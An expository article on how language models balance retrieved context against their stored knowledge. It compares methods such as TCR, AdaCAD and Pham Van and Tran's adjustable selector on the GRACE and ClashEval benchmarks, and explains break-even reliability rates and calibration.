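Training added 3 points when the context was right and 15 when it was wrong, so on average the trained model beats its untrained version whatever the share of right contexts. Plain reading is still 9 points better than the trained model when the context is right, and it scores higher overall once more than about 77 percent of contexts are right. This break-even point ranges from 56 percent on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, to 96 percent on RedditQA, which uses real mistakes from Reddit posts.

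Signs of quality can also mislead. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) varied the label, date, source and position of an outdated note in an AI agent's memory. A falsely recent date did the most damage in the largest models, while an official-sounding source made little difference at any size. Placing the outdated note first made a 0.6-billion-parameter model rely on it more, but 4- and 8-billion-parameter models rely on it less. A model that learns to trust recent dates benefits only while wrong documents rarely have them.

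### The same question with four contexts

To test their argument, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark of questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each question appears with four versions of its context.

| State | What the context contains |
|---|---|
| Clean | The facts that lead to the right answer |
| Broken | The same facts with a necessary one missing |
| Wrong branch | Altered facts that lead to a wrong answer |
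| Competing | Both the right facts and the altered ones |

In one wrong-branch case, the context gives the Alabama Hall of Fame as John Steinbeck's award. A model that simply read the context repeated this, but it named the Nobel Prize when asked what it knew. The question and the model's knowledge are the same in all four states, so any difference between the states comes from the context.

The next table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B on 675 questions, again as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. The plain reader is the model with a prompt that lets it use either source or decline to answer. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced TCR, a trained controller that steers the model between its sources. AdaCAD amplifies the context's influence in proportion to how far the context shifts the model's predictions.

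| Method | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| TCR | 56.7 | 24.7 | −41.5 | 27.9 | 17.0 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 | 35.0 |

AdaCAD has the best score on clean contexts and the worst on wrong ones. In a mix of the two, it would beat the plain reader only if more than 79 percent of contexts were clean, and TCR would need about 96 percent. AdaCAD fails on wrong contexts because a large disagreement between the model and the context doesn't show which is right. When the context was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

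In Pham Van and Tran's system, the model first uses its stored knowledge to write short notes about the question and the supplied facts, in six separate runs. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then processes the context together with the notes and writes out what each source supports. A trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It gives the most probable answer if that probability exceeds one half, and otherwise "I don't know".

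The selector assumes by default that 25 percent of contexts are right. A user can state a different reliability, *q*, and the selector then changes the probability *P* of every answer that comes from the context:

$$
\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{P}{1-P} \times \frac{q/(1-q)}{0.25/0.75}
$$

Suppose the selector gives the document's answer a probability of 0.40, too low for the selector to output that answer. Setting *q* to 75 percent raises the odds from 2:3 to 6:1, a probability of 0.86, while setting it to 10 percent lowers the probability to 0.18. The formula is exact only if the change is a label shift and the original probabilities are accurate.

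The formula changes nothing at the default setting, so the system's score of 35.0 isn't evidence that an adjustable setting helps. Most of the gain comes from the notes. Without them, the score falls to 20.6, below the plain reader's.

Pham Van and Tran provide better evidence in a second experiment, where they mixed clean and wrong-branch contexts in different proportions and set *q* to the true proportion. With Llama-3.1-8B, their system beat the best other method by 11 to 12 points when 10 or 25 percent of contexts were clean, by about 4 points at 50 and 75 percent, and by less than 1 point at 99 percent. The leads at 75 percent and above could be due to chance. The researchers picked the best other method at each proportion after seeing the scores, which favours the other methods, but only their own system received the true proportion.

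For Qwen3.5-35B, the other model in the study, raising *q* from 25 to 99 percent increased the clean score from 64.3 to 73.3 but cut the wrong-branch score from 17.9 to −63.7. The 99 percent setting is better than the 25 percent setting only when more than about 90 percent of contexts are right.

### How fair the test was to TCR

To train TCR, Ye and colleagues start from Wikidata facts and have GPT-4o write a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement for each one. They then train two encoders, which turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). One learns to place both the paraphrase and the contradiction close to the original, because they share its topic, while the other learns to place only the paraphrase close, because it makes the same claim. Comparing the question and the context with each encoder gives two signals, and a third signal estimates whether the model can answer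 from memory. Small networks turn the three signals into vectors that go in front of the prompt, along with 20 other trained vectors. The language model's weights don't change.

TCR has no input for how reliable the context is. Ye and colleagues found that models dropped their own answer about 42 percent of the time when the memory signal was below 0.3, but only 4 percent of the time when it was above 0.7. They summarise this as a rule to trust memory above 0.7, and because that threshold is the same in every use, the rule is the kind of fixed policy the argument is about.

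TCR did much better in its original study. With Llama-3-8B and a single web page per question, it answered 54.8 percent of Natural Questions correctly, against 51.2 percent for the best of three competing methods. The original results on misleading contexts are harder to interpret, because Ye and colleagues label their measure of harm as better when lower but mark the high values as best in their table. On one dataset, TCR scored 61.9 and plain prompting scored 19.5.

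The GRACE comparison puts TCR at some disadvantage. Its creators released neither a trained version nor the training data, so Pham Van and Tran rebuilt it from the published code, fixed three faults and used Qwen instead of GPT-4o to write the statements. They did not train it on GRACE, but they trained their own network and selector on 1,000 other GRACE questions in all four states. Part of the 18-point gap between the two systems may therefore be due to this training. Comparing TCR with the plain reader is fairer because neither was trained on GRACE, although the rebuilt TCR may be weaker than the original.

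The scoring also penalises methods that rarely decline to answer. Pham Van and Tran used *ClashEval* as an outside test. On its altered documents, the plain reader answered 80 percent of questions and TCR answered 95 percent. They were nearly level on accuracy, with the plain reader answering about 13 percent of all questions correctly and TCR about 11 percent. But TCR gave more wrong answers, so it scored 17 points lower once errors counted against it.

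TCR also doesn't use preference pairs, so its result on GRACE is weak evidence about how *RULE* or *KnowPO* would perform there. The result does show that a trained controller can do worse than the model it controls.

### Where the advantage disappears

The system can't help much when the model has little useful knowledge to weigh against the documents. On Housing Statute QA, a set of yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen3.5-35B answered 60 percent of the questions wrong from memory. The system scored 2.0 at its default setting, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader. Raising *q* to 99 percent raised the system's score to 8.8. On another set of Wikidata questions that both models answered badly from memory, the system roughly tied with the plain reader. The sensible policy in such cases is to follow the documents or decline to answer, which a plain reader already does.

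Another problem is that the system's advantage on *ClashEval* depended on most of the documents being altered. With 89 percent of them altered, the system scored −29.1 overall with Llama-3.1-8B, against −40.2 for the plain reader. On the unaltered documents, it scored 44.8 and the plain reader 75.3. The plain reader would therefore have scored higher overall if more than about 35 percent of the documents had been unaltered. Raising *q* didn't close the gap, because a formatting fault often removed the document's answer from the list of candidates.

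The selector was also badly overconfident on *ClashEval*, assigning an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18 percent of the time. It had been trained on lists of facts and was now tested on ordinary prose, so the type of document had changed as well as the proportion of right contexts. With Qwen3.5-35B, choosing a suitable *q* kept the system at least level with the plain reader at every proportion tested. An adjustable setting is therefore useful only if the probabilities it adjusts are reasonably accurate on the new type of document.

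### Choosing and updating the balance

If the context's reliability is likely to stay stable, a developer can match the ratio of helpful to harmful flips in the training pairs to the ratio expected in use. Mining a random sample of real questions and keeping every flip produces this ratio automatically, but equalizing the two kinds of flips afterwards removes it. None of the preference studies has tested this kind of matching against an equal split.

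Changing the retriever or document collection means measuring the context's reliability again, and mining the flips again if the proportion of wrong documents has changed. Checking 300 questions with known answers is enough to estimate context reliability to within about 5 or 6 percentage points. Under label shift, a method from Lipton and colleagues can estimate the new proportion without new labels. Suppose a detector is known to flag 80 percent of wrong documents and 20 percent of right ones, and it flags 32 percent of the new documents. If *w* is the share that are wrong, then 0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.32, so *w* is 20 percent. The estimate will be off if the new wrong documents are easier or harder to detect than the old ones.

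When reliability changes often or differs between customers, retraining each time is impractical and an adjustable setting makes more sense. The simplest setting is a statement of the reliability in the prompt, but small models respond poorly to that. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with about 2 billion parameters on four-choice questions, each with a hint from a source of stated accuracy. Raising that accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should increase the log-odds of the suggested answer by 5.89, but the increase was 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Both models still moved towards the hint when the prompt gave its source an accuracy of zero, and explicit warnings weakened this effect without eliminating it. Larger models may do better, but a developer should test this before relying on it.

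Training a model to take the reliability as an input may not work either. Pham Van and Tran tried this with an earlier version of their selector and found almost no effect on data unlike its training set, so they switched to the formula. Another option is CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context: Fine-Grained Control of Knowledge Reliance in Language Models* (2025). It has a single parameter that shifts the model's predictions towards memory or context. On Llama-2-7B, it moved reliance on memory from 14.9 to 70.3 percent on average. But the parameter isn't a probability, so a developer would have to find the right value for each level of reliability by experiment.

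Following Provost and Fawcett's advice, a developer could train two or three LoRA adapters on different mixes of preference pairs, measure each on right and wrong contexts, discard any adapter that another beats on both, and switch between the rest as the reliability of the context changes. This would take less computation than Pham Van and Tran's system because each question would still need only one model answer. Their system makes about 12 calls and takes 6.3 seconds per question on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.27 seconds for the plain reader. Nobody has yet tested this design on harmful flips.

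The right setting can also differ between topics within one system. On questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns a company, Pham Van and Tran's default setting lowered Qwen3.5-35B's score on clean contexts by 16 points relative to the plain reader, probably because the model's memory was out of date. Those questions need a higher *q* than questions on which the model's memory is unlikely to become outdated, such as the capital of an Australian state.
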